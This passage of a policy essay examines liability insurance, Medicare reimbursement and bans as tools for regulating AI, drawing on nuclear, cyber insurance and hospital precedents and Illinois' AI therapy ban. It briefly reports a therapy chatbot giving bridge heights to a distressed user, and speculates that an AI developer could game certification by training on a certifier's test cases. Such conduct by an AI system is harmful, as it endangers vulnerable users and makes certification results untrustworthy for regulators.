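He gives less weight to firms being judgment-proof. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and Microsoft or Alphabet could pay that much without insurance. In 2025 he was less sure about start-ups such as Anthropic, whose assets were mostly staff and ideas. Anthropic has since become far richer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the company's filing ahead of its public share sale, reports that it has $131 billion on hand. It has also committed roughly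 $800 billion to computing power, so it may not keep that cash. For now, it could pay any claim that an insurer could. The case for requiring it to buy insurance therefore depends on whether an insurer would judge the danger more soberly than its managers do.

R exceeds M only if the insurer makes a serious effort, and Trout draws on a large literature about when insurers do. Insurers focus most on a few big customers, and people in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. When one loss could bankrupt the insurer, it can't sell cheap policies and work out the right price from the claims, so it has to study how an accident might happen. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their policyholders own, do best. A single insurer for the whole industry also keeps the benefit of its own safety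 research, which deals with Abraham and Schwarcz's worry about competitors.

Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer could save money by keeping the industry's standards low, because reasonable care mostly means following established practice. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which low standards don't save anyone money.

Studies of pollution insurance fit the model fairly well. Insurance sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse, but it seems to have reduced the harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks.

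Trout also lists risks that insurers handle badly, some of which occur in AI. When harm takes years to surface, as with a missed tumour, the insurer can't promptly raise the premium of a hospital whose software misses too many. Insurers also struggle with criminals, who adapt, and with technology that changes quickly. Frontier AI involves both, so his favourable verdict depends heavily on the design of the insurance scheme.

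### A compulsory policy for catastrophes

Trout expects little from a law that only makes every AI business buy liability insurance. If the law required about $100 million of cover and allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes and compete on price for everything else. The largest developers would use pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one firm they insure. A captive has no reason to challenge its parent's optimism. AI data centres are already driving demand for captives, though so far for physical risks (Naik, 2026, *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*).

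His own proposal would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The policy could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Pure captives would not qualify, and the insurer would need a strong credit rating.

Few existing insurers would sell such a policy. Those Trout spoke to might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Governments would therefore encourage the developers to set up a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers form a compulsory pool if the developers didn't. The pool would charge more than the mutual and probably do less for safety.

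Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could gain from a law requiring AI insurance. He states that the company did not fund the research. He had also argued for compulsory cover when he was an independent researcher, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024).

Anthropic could probably afford the premium. At 6% to 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so even the higher figure is under 1% of a year's revenue at that pace. But a premium that small is a weak incentive. Halving it would save the company at most $100 million a year, which is unlikely to change its decision about a major release.

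Most of the pressure would have to come from insurers' power to refuse cover, which would also deny developers permission to operate. An insurer with that power does much the same job as a licensing agency. Trout wants the compulsory pool in reserve so that AI development doesn't stop if nobody will insure it. But developers who know the pool will cover them have less to fear from a refusal.

A mutual would also have very few members. If five developers shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay $400 million, so membership would be close to self-insurance. Unlike self-insurance, a mutual would give each member a reason to inspect its rivals, because their carelessness could cost it money. For those inspections, members would have to open their most valuable systems to competitors, or at least to the mutual's engineers.

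### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear operators accepted a similar bargain in 1957. Utilities wouldn't build reactors without more insurance than insurers would offer. In the Price-Anderson Act, Congress required operators to buy as much private cover as the market would sell, which was then $60 million, and promised another $500 million from the government. The Act capped total liability to victims at $560 million.

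The act also channels liability to the operator. The operator's insurance policy pays for the harm even if the firm that built the reactor or supplied a valve was at fault, so victims don't have to find out which company to sue. In a serious accident the operator gives up most of its legal defences, which makes its liability close to strict.

Private money has since replaced most of the government's share. Each site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The two layers together provide about $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has promised to do whatever is needed to compensate the public, without saying who would pay.

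The second layer gives each operator a reason to worry about the others, and the industry has set up institutions to address that worry. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for those that score badly. A separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which does its own inspections. Trout recounts how the institute forced out one utility's two top executives by showing the board and the federal regulator the warnings the executives had ignored.

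The insurers seem to have judged the risk well. In 1981, researchers calculated that the premiums implied serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operating one reactor. The latest government-commissioned estimate was once in 20,000 years. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that a 1992 review of actual incidents showed the insurers had been closer. Insurers charge extra for uncertainty, so some of that accuracy may have been ordinary caution, but Trout thinks AI developers lack that caution.

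The precedent has two weaknesses. First, insurers now risk less than they did in 1957, after adjusting for inflation. Their limit then was $60 million, or about $700 million in today's money, and it is now $500 million. Second, every American reactor also needs a federal licence and receives federal inspections, so nobody can tell how much of the industry's safety record is due to its insurers. Nuclear power therefore shows that insurance can work alongside a prohibition, but not that it can replace one.

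### What happened in cyber insurance

Tomei and colleagues treat cyber insurance as a model for AI. But Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers spent more than two decades trying to make their customers more secure and mostly failed.

The insurers' first difficulty was not knowing how often attacks happened. State laws made companies report breaches of personal data, but companies could keep most other attacks quiet, and usually did, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Most early policies therefore covered little except data breaches. Insurers later built up records from their own claims, but attackers kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, rose far more than insurers had expected. Insurers doubled or tripled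 many customers' premiums in response.

Insurers also had trouble telling secure companies from insecure ones. They mostly relied on long questionnaires, which can show whether a company uses encryption but often not whether it has set it up properly. Closer inspection would have annoyed customers, and brokers could take them to a less demanding insurer. So most insurers set premiums by revenue or industry, as in the third row of the table above, and a company that spent money on security often paid no less for its insurance.

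Cyber insurers commonly require firewalls, encryption and multi-factor authentication, but often without good evidence about which of these prevents the most harm. They should have been able to learn this from their own claims. But after an attack, the insurer usually supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation, and those lawyers may not want a record of which safeguards were missing, since a plaintiff could use it in court. This effort to limit liability has made it harder for insurers to learn which safeguards work.

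Finally, many customers depend on the same few suppliers. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $20 million. If all 1,000 rely on one cloud provider with a 1% yearly chance of failing, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the provider fails. Cyber insurers have responded by setting high deductibles and being cautious about how much they cover. AI risk is concentrated in the same way, because many products run on a handful of models.

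Trout judges cyber insurance's record more favourably. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers that year paid out only 32.4% of what they collected in premiums. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty software update crashed computers around the world, didn't cause a large rise in premiums. Trout blames the losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which sent office workers home to poorly protected networks. The pandemic can explain only part of those losses if the surge in ransomware began in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say.

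The two accounts are mostly compatible. An insurer can make a steady profit by predicting the average loss and excluding the worst cases, without making any customer safer. Trout accepts that his figures provide little evidence about whether insurers priced each customer correctly, and insurers reward precautions through the price they charge each customer.

His better reply is that regulators know as little as insurers do, and Schwarcz and Wolff concede this. They would require incident reports first, as California's SB 53 now does for large AI developers. They think that if governments had made companies report cyberattacks twenty years ago, insurers today would know far more about which defences work. On this view, insurance can't do much for safety until there is a reporting rule, and insurers are unlikely to produce the data themselves.

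### Why driverless cars are different

Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for driverless cars because crashes are hard to hide and common enough for insurers to learn from. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, estimate that American road collisions cause about 5.2 million injuries and 40,000 deaths a year, so insurers have a large record of human driving to compare driverless cars with.

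In 2024, researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re and the driverless taxi company Waymo compared insurance claims involving Waymo's cars with the number expected from human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to two bodily injury claims, against about 26 expected, and nine property damage claims, against 78 expected. Waymo employees helped write the study, and both injury claims were still open, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. An insurer with figures like these can charge a safer fleet lower premiums without understanding its software.

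However, insurers may not keep this business. Weil and colleagues expect responsibility for crashes to move from drivers to the companies that make the cars and their software. A driver needs insurance because one bad crash could ruin her, while a large manufacturer can pay for crashes out of its own funds. Insurers would then lose much of their influence over the AI risk they can measure best. The manufacturer would still have a reason to take care, because it would pay for the crashes itself.

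### The insurance market in 2026

Insurers are now excluding AI from many ordinary policies. ISO, which drafts policy wording for American insurers, has three standard exclusions for general liability cover, the basic policy that most businesses carry. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, when the harm arises from generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes injury and damage from the part of the policy that covers a business's products and finished work.

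A lawyer quoted by Jergler has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the clauses, and thinks insurers will soon adopt them. By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and errors and omissions policies (which cover professional mistakes). The ISO clauses would probably apply to software that generates text about a patient, but might not apply to a scan reader that only marks suspicious spots, depending on how the policy defines generative AI.

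Many other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, warns that this could lead to disputes over claims. Courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour, which gives insurers another reason to add exclusions.

John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has argued against broad AI exclusions. He told investors in October that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A colleague added that AI is often so bound up with older risks that nobody will be able to separate its part in causing a loss. Marsh earns its money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping policies broad, but the problem is real. If an employee pays a fraudster after an AI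 assistant summarises an invoice wrongly, an AI exclusion could lead to a long dispute about what caused the loss.

Unlike the other tools of regulation by insurance, an exclusion sets no requirements for the customer and offers no discount for good behaviour. It puts the loss back on the business, which removes the moral hazard, and a business that could pay may become more careful. A business that couldn't pay is as judgment-proof as it was before it had insurance, and its victims may get nothing. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries about the opposite effect, that businesses without cover will avoid useful AI.

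Some insurers see the gap as a business opportunity. From January 2027, the cyber insurer Cowbell will sell a separate policy to American businesses that use AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy pays after an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or giving unsafe output. It can cover money an agent sends to the wrong place, charges run up by an agent stuck in a loop, and claims by people who suffer injury or discrimination.

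The definition of an incident may do some good, because a business can show that its agent exceeded its authority only if it has decided what that authority was. The policy also pays for preserving evidence after an incident, which could help with the missing records in cyber insurance. But it may also cover fines and punitive damages where the law allows, and punitive damages that an insurer pays will deter the business only if the insurer then raises its premium. Cowbell's announcement named no maximum payout and no required safeguards, and whether the policy makes anyone more careful will depend largely on those terms.

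The catastrophes that concern Trout would come from the companies that build AI, rather than from users such as Cowbell's customers. Anthropic has now warned in a filing that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, as EconoTimes reports. Its current insurance may not give "sufficient coverage" for the harm, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). This warning agrees with what insurers told Trout, although companies list every danger they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits.

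*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) lists more specific disclosures. Anthropic has promised to cover some other parties' losses without a limit (uncapped indemnities), so it is acting as an insurer in those cases. The cost of insuring its directors and officers is rising, and its insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Insurers have understood that kind of harm for decades, and the settlement was smaller than the $2 billion of catastrophe cover that Trout would require each developer to buy.

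## The case for reimbursement conditions: paying only for AI that meets a standard

Payers supply a hospital's income, so their decisions affect it much sooner than an insurer's threat of a cost that may never arrive. Suppose the scan-reading software costs a hospital $20 a scan and the hospital does 50,000 scans a year. If payers add $25 a scan for using the software, the hospital gains $250,000 a year. If they add nothing, it loses $1 million. The law permits the software in both cases, but few hospitals would keep it without the added payment unless it saved them money elsewhere.

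A payer can cover an AI tool only for the kinds of patients that studies show it helps, and can change the price as evidence comes in. A payer's mistakes should also do less damage than a regulator's, because a hospital that disagrees can keep using the tool at its own expense.

Medicare is large enough to try paying only for AI that meets a standard. In November 2026, when CMS announced its 2027 rules for paying doctors, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the government was "changing what Medicare pays for to change what our health system delivers". Private insurers often follow Medicare. *In the Shadow of a Giant* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2017) estimated that when Medicare raises a doctor's fee by $1, private insurers raise theirs by $1.16.

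Hospitals seem to neglect tools that nobody pays for. According to a Bipartisan Policy Center analysis cited in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026), limited payment has held back some promising clinical AI and pushed health systems towards administrative AI, which has a more reliable financial return. *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, gives an example. The hospital group Mass General Brigham built a remote programme for high blood pressure that used algorithms to guide treatment, but struggled to expand it, partly because it had no lasting source of payment.

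The same evidence suggests a limit on the payer's power. Hospitals buy administrative AI without any special payment because it saves labour or, as with AI scribes that write up doctors' notes, can raise billing. A reimbursement condition has most influence over tools that help patients but lose the hospital money, and little over tools that pay for themselves, whether or not they help patients.

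### Five ways Medicare pays for clinical AI

Medicare pays a hospital a fixed sum for most inpatient stays, set by the patient's diagnosis and treatment. The hospital normally gets nothing extra for software used during the stay. A vendor that wants separate payment has five main routes.

| Route | Who decides | What the AI must show | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local decision | One of Medicare's regional contractors | That it is "reasonable and necessary" for certain patients | A payment for each use in that region |
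| Permanent billing code | The American Medical Association (AMA) grants the code and CMS sets the price | Any FDA clearance it needs, wide use, and published evidence that it works | A national rate for each use |
| Temporary add-on | CMS | That it is new, costly and a substantial improvement for patients | Up to 65% of its cost, for two or three years |
| Coverage with evidence development | CMS | That it is promising enough to study | The usual payment, but only for patients in an approved study or registry |
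| ACCESS | CMS | Good results in the patients it helps to manage | A yearly sum per patient, half of it dependent on results |

Software that measures plaque, the fatty deposits in the arteries of the heart, has used two of these routes. The AMA first gave it temporary codes, which carry no national fee for doctors, and left the coverage decision to the private contractors that process Medicare's claims. In late 2024 several agreed to cover it for certain patients with chest pain. Medicare was then paying hospital outpatient departments about $950 per analysis. Contractors can disagree, so a vendor can have paying customers in one state and none in another.

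The software then received a permanent code. Since January 2026, Medicare has paid doctors a national rate of just over $1,000 for each analysis, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). Only three AI tools had such a code at the time, out of well over a thousand that the FDA has authorized.

The AMA asks for published evidence that a service works, but software can find plaque accurately without preventing heart attacks. Amol Navathe, a University of Pennsylvania researcher and former vice chair of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, told the university's health economics institute, Penn LDI, that a service can get a billing code without meeting a standard of clinical effectiveness.

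A vendor can also fail because Medicare already pays someone else for the work. CMS has been reluctant to pay for AI that detects lung nodules, the small spots on a CT scan that may be cancer. Dr Lauren Nicola explains in Diagnostic Imaging's *Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT* (2026) that one key reason is that the payment might duplicate existing codes. If a radiologist's fee already covers looking for nodules, Medicare would be paying twice for one search by adding a fee for the software. Without that added fee, the hospital has to pay for the software, even if it catches nodules that the radiologist would miss.

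Temporary add-on payments are meant for technology so new that Medicare's fixed payments don't yet reflect its cost. In 2020, CMS approved an add-on of up to $1,040 per patient for Viz LVO, which looks for signs of a blocked artery in the brain and alerts a stroke specialist. Medicare pays 65% of the technology's cost or 65% of the hospital's loss on the stay, whichever is less. If the software costs $1,600 per patient, a hospital that loses $1,000 on the stay receives an add-on of $650. If the fixed payment covers the cost of the stay, the hospital gets no add-on.

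Navathe sees a perverse incentive, since a vendor that has to prove its product is expensive has a reason to price it high. Until recently, some products had to prove only that they were expensive, because an FDA programme for promising devices stood in for evidence of newness and improvement. CMS is now ending that exemption, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), written for hospital finance managers. But CMS still approves add-on payments for AI, including one in August 2026 for Aidoc software that checks body CT scans for a range of urgent problems, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026).

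Coverage with evidence development is the only route designed to test whether a treatment works while Medicare pays for it. In 2023 CMS agreed to cover lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug with a list price of $26,500 a year, if the doctor entered the patient's results in a registry. Under the same condition, Medicare would pay hospitals for the scan reader only if they tracked which flagged spots turned out to be cancer and which cancers the software missed.

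Navathe thinks that limiting coverage to patients in an approved study may be Medicare's only current way to take clinical effectiveness into account. CMS has used this condition sparingly because it is complicated to run and slow to produce a final decision. CMS first applied it in 2012, to a method of replacing heart valves through a blood vessel. In 2026 it proposed covering a new group of patients, those with severe valve disease but no symptoms, again only within an approved study (Kelly (2026), in *CMS proposes Medicare coverage expansion for TAVR*). That is slow for a procedure, and software may go through many versions in the same time.

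ACCESS is a ten-year Medicare programme that began in July 2026 and pays companies to manage chronic illness. It started with more than 150 participants and covers heart and metabolic disease, muscle and joint problems, and mental health. For a patient with an early condition such as high blood pressure, the first-year rate is $360. Medicare pays half in advance and holds back the rest until it sees results. Each company decides how to divide the work between people and software. PHTI expects the low rates to push companies towards AI, although the programme doesn't require it.

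Medicare's older way of paying for remote care rewards activity. A doctor can bill roughly $100 a month for remote monitoring, in which a patient sends in readings from a device at home, as long as the patient sends enough data and staff spend enough time on it. HFMA describes a trial in which automated texts reminded people with high blood pressure to check it. Clinicians changed the medication of patients with high readings more often, but after six months the two groups did not differ significantly in blood pressure control. The extra work would still have earned money under a fee for each service, but the company would have lost part of its payment under ACCESS.

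### Why fee-for-service fits software badly

Medicare bases doctors' fees largely on the time and skill a service takes and the cost of running a practice. Navathe and Sita Kottilil argued in *Health Affairs* in January 2026 that this works poorly for AI, because software can do the same task for one more patient at almost no cost. Navathe compares AI to a prescription drug, which is expensive to develop and cheap to manufacture. The maker charges as much as buyers will pay, and payers limit use by making patients pay a share. But unlike a drug, AI can change after approval, so a price that matched the value of last year's version may be wrong for this year's.

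Volume makes the problem worse. A radiologist can read only so many scans in a day, which limits how much Medicare can spend on her work, but software has no such limit. At $20 a scan, running it on 10 million scans a year would cost $200 million, not counting follow-up visits and biopsies, and the vendor would have a strong incentive to find more scans to run it on.

AI can also change what doctors earn. A doctor who sees 16 patients a day at $100 each earns $1,600. If AI halves the length of a visit and the fee stays the same, she can see 32 patients and earn $3,200. If the payer also halves the fee, she sees 32 patients for the same $1,600 and has to pay for the software. If AI manages half her patients' care so well that they no longer need to come in, her income falls to $800.

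The first case is PHTI's main worry about tools that assist doctors. The extra visits may be worth paying for if people were waiting for care, but spending rises either way. The other two cases resemble the problem described in HFMA's *Fee-for-service payment approach creates obstacles to AI adoption by physicians* (2026), which cites an analysis concluding that most of the efficiency gains from clinical AI come at the expense of physicians' reimbursement. Fee-for-service can therefore pay too much for AI that adds work and too little for AI that removes it.

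An alternative is to pay a fixed sum per patient, so that a doctor who avoids unnecessary visits keeps the savings. In its report, PHTI prefers this to fee-for-service but doubts it is enough. Most hospitals deal with several payers, and it makes little sense to redesign care for the fraction of patients whose payer rewards it. Savings may also take years to appear and then go to someone else. In a survey of 276 organisations with contracts that reward them for controlling costs, only a third had adopted digital tools for treating opioid addiction, and those mostly added them to their usual care.

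PHTI proposes starting with a price high enough to attract developers, lowering it as use grows, and withholding part of the payment until results are available. Those results should be compared with the care patients would actually have received, which for many people with high blood pressure is very little. Fewer than one in four American adults with the condition have it under control.

The report came out of a workshop that included developers and investors. Nobody has yet tested its pricing scheme. To lower the price at the right speed, a payer has to know what the software costs to run and how much good it does, and the vendor knows more about both than the payer does. PHTI also concedes that if the payer cuts the price too far, hospitals will avoid the technology or use it only where it makes money.

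### The manufacturers' reply and Medicare's latest decisions

Manufacturers complain more about uncertainty than about price. In a February letter to the government, the device makers' trade association AdvaMed (2026) said that CMS had asked for comments on digital medicine for eight years but had done little to clarify what it would cover or pay. AdvaMed argues that the lack of clarity keeps useful technology from patients. Hospitals similarly complain that Medicare's payment policies are too narrow for the AI equipment now on sale.

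The argument doesn't depend on the motives of AdvaMed's members, who would receive the money. Without payment, a vendor has few users, and without users it struggles to collect the evidence it needs to get paid. An investor at PHTI's workshop said that "capital flees uncertainty" and praised ACCESS mainly because it will last ten years.

According to Bettelheim, device and technology companies want a dedicated payment system for algorithmic services that the FDA has authorized. This approach is harder to defend. If 510(k) clearance, which requires only equivalence to an older product, were also enough for payment, the payer would add no standard of its own.

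Medicare has moved part of the way towards the manufacturers' position. In July 2026 CMS proposed an interim payment policy for hospital outpatient departments. It would call these products "software as a medical service" and temporarily place them in payment categories for new technology (Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*). Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* describes the policy as the agency's first attempt at a standard payment structure for such software. A parallel proposal would move algorithm-only laboratory services onto the physician fee schedule (McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways*).

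In November, a payment rule recognised software as a medical service, but CMS is still asking the industry how to value some AI services. The categories for new technology are essentially price bands based on expected cost, so they make a vendor's income more predictable without requiring better evidence that patients benefit. CMS has promised a fuller plan for next year, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026).

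CMS also published an eight-page roadmap for clinical AI in November. It proposes paying for results in prevention, screening and chronic illness, starting with lower-risk uses and allowing AI more independence as evidence accumulates. Under the roadmap, AI should be "better than today" in safety and effectiveness. How demanding this standard is depends on whose care is used for comparison. Software that manages blood pressure slightly worse than a good specialist would mean worse care for the specialist's patients but a large improvement for people who see no doctor. A single national standard would have to pick one comparison, and Shavell's regulator faces the same difficulty when it sets one rule for very different cases.

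CMS had already extended ACCESS to more chronic conditions in September (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*), and the administration now wants to expand it to primary care. PHTI's report suggests caution because paying for results requires an outcome that Medicare can measure and trace to the company's work. Blood pressure qualifies, but a primary care patient may have four illnesses and three doctors, so nobody can tell whose work led to an improvement.

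Stopping payment is also harder than the theory of reimbursement conditions implies. CMS had planned to end payment for remote monitoring done by outside companies, but after an outcry from the virtual care industry it postponed the change for two years, until 2029 (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*). Companies will fight to keep a market that a payer has created, so a generous starting price may not fall as easily as PHTI hopes.

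### Paying for electronic records

The United States has already used payment to spread a medical technology. In 2008, only about 9% of its general hospitals had even a basic electronic record system. The next year Congress passed the HITECH Act, which offered doctors up to $44,000 each from Medicare over five years for adopting electronic records, and hospitals millions of dollars. The software needed government-approved certification, and doctors and hospitals had to show "meaningful use" of it, for example by sending prescriptions electronically. From 2015, Medicare cut payments to those who had not complied.

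By 2015, about 84% of hospitals had a basic electronic health record system. The programme cost more than $35 billion, and some hospitals would have bought a system anyway. *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) estimates the programme's effect by comparing eligible hospitals with those the law left out, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Annual growth in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals, and from 0.1 to 3.3 among the others. The payments therefore seem to have added about 8 percentage points a year, although the two kinds of hospital differ in other ways.

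The government paid mostly for the installation and use of software, and that is mostly what it got. It had also hoped that patients' records would follow them from one hospital to another. But Holmgren, Patel and Adler-Milstein (2017) found in *Progress in Interoperability* that fewer than a third of hospitals in 2015 were finding, sending, receiving and integrating records electronically. Certification tested whether software could exchange data under set conditions, but hospitals still risked losing patients to rivals, and vendors risked losing customers, if they made records easy to move.

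Certification didn't always show even that the software worked. In 2017 the vendor eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle federal allegations that it had cheated on certification testing. The government alleged that the company had typed in only the 16 drug codes it needed for the test, when the software was supposed to retrieve any code from a full database. An AI developer could do something similar by training a scan reader on the cases a certifier is known to use.

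Congress eventually turned to a prohibition. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made it illegal to block the exchange of health information without a good reason, with penalties for developers of up to $1 million per violation. The payments had got the software installed, but they hadn't overcome the commercial reasons for not sharing the records in it.

### Refusing to pay for hospital infections

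Medicare has also experimented with withholding money. A complication can move a patient into a higher payment group, so a hospital that gave someone an infection could earn more for treating it. In October 2008 Medicare stopped counting certain complications that arose in hospital, including severe bedsores, injuries from falls, and infections from catheters placed in a vein or the bladder. If a stay paid $10,000 without the infection and $14,000 with it, the hospital would now receive $10,000.

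Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals*, followed infection rates at 398 hospitals and health systems. Bloodstream infections from catheters fell by 4.8% a quarter before the nonpayment rule and by 4.7% a quarter after it. Urinary infections from catheters showed no significant benefit either. Pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the rule did not cover, declined at much the same pace throughout. Hospitals were evidently getting better at preventing infections for reasons other than the rule.

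*Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (Waters et al., 2015) found a more favourable result using different data, from 1,381 hospitals. The policy was associated with improvements of about 10% in the trends for both kinds of catheter infection, but with no change in bedsores or falls that caused injury. Medicare changed the rule for all these hospitals at once, so neither study could compare them with similar hospitals that were exempt. Together, the studies suggest that the policy had a small effect at best, perhaps only on harms that hospitals already knew how to prevent.

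Little money was at stake, because a seriously ill patient usually has several complications, and any that the rule didn't exclude could keep the stay in the higher payment group. In *Medicare's Policy Not to Pay for Treating Hospital-Acquired Conditions*, McNair, Luft and Bindman (2009) calculated from Californian records that the rule would cut Medicare's payments by about $1.1 million a year nationwide. That is a few hundred dollars a year per hospital, while the electronic records programme offered each doctor $44,000.

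The amount of money at stake does not explain everything. Medicare later began taking 1% of all inpatient payments, a substantial sum, from the quarter of hospitals with the worst record on hospital-acquired conditions such as infections. *Changes in Hospital Safety Following Penalties in the US Hospital Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Sankaran and colleagues, 2019) compared hospitals on either side of the cut-off and found no significant improvement from being penalised. A hospital can buy a record system once and an auditor can verify the purchase, but preventing infections takes daily effort by hundreds of staff. A hospital that improves may also remain in the bottom quarter if the others improve too.

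A condition that requires hospitals to enter every AI-read scan in a registry resembles the records programme, and hospitals would probably comply if the payment covered the work. A condition that withholds money for missed tumours is closer to the infection rule, and would need much larger sums and a reliable way to detect the misses.

ACCESS puts half the payment at risk, a far larger share than the infection rule did, but the payment itself is small. Suppose a patient's blood pressure stays high under automated care, and $150 of a nurse's time would raise the chance of meeting the target from 40% to 70%. If Medicare released the withheld $180 patient by patient, the nurse's help would add $54 to the company's expected income. The company would expect to lose $96 by paying for it, even if preventing one stroke would save Medicare many times that.

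## The case for licences and bans

The company that saves $96 by not paying for the nurse doesn't break any rule. Payment rules leave that choice to the company, and a company that is willing to pay the price will go ahead. Lawmakers have reason to take the choice away when no price they could set would lead to the right decision.

The legal economist Robert Cooter, in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), tied this to what officials know. If they can measure the harm from an activity but can't tell how much of the activity is best, they should charge for the harm and let people decide how much to do. If they can tell which conduct is acceptable but would make large errors in valuing the harm from other conduct, they should forbid that other conduct. Expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk vary so widely that charging for it is difficult, as Weil's drug-trial example showed. But experts also disagree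 about which precautions would be enough, and a regulator needs some view on which are enough before it can forbid everything else.

Deciding in advance also helps where liability is weak because victims rarely sue or the firm can't pay. Someone whose chatbot therapist talked her out of seeing a doctor may never connect the advice with the harm that followed, and even if she sued, a small app developer could pay her little. An agency that tests software before release can act without waiting for a victim to sue, whether or not the developer could pay damages. Money also can't make up for every harm, since damages for a death go to the family and do nothing for the patient.

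Some uses of AI seem wrong at any price. Most people would object to a government that scored citizens on their general conduct and cut off services to the low scorers, even if it compensated them. Charging for bad conduct can also make it look acceptable. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. A much larger fine might have worked, but parents seem to have treated this one as the cost of a service.

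Prohibitions differ in what would make the software lawful. Only a new law can lift an outright ban, whereas a licensing rule allows the software once the evidence is good enough. A rule that a human must make the decision lets the software do everything else, but it may not decide, however well it performs in tests.

### Illinois bans AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois made it illegal to offer the public therapy, including therapy by AI over the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if the AI works from a recorded session. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make its own therapeutic decisions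 or "detect emotions or mental states". The state's professional regulator can investigate suspected violations and impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation (IDFPR, 2025).

Legislators had examples of what they feared. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* describes a study in which a user told a therapy chatbot about losing a job and asked about tall bridges. The chatbot expressed sympathy, then gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers.

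Ash, an app sold as "the first AI designed for therapy", began turning away users in Illinois almost at once after the ban, according to AEI's *Illinois bans AI therapy*, and no one had to sue or prove an injury first. Meditation apps such as Calm remain lawful because the act exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, as Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) explains. It is less clear how the act applies to a general chatbot that people use as a therapist, or to an app that adds a disclaimer. The Daily Herald reports that the regulator will act on complaints, so someone still has to notice that something went wrong, and the ban loses part of its advantage over lawsuits.

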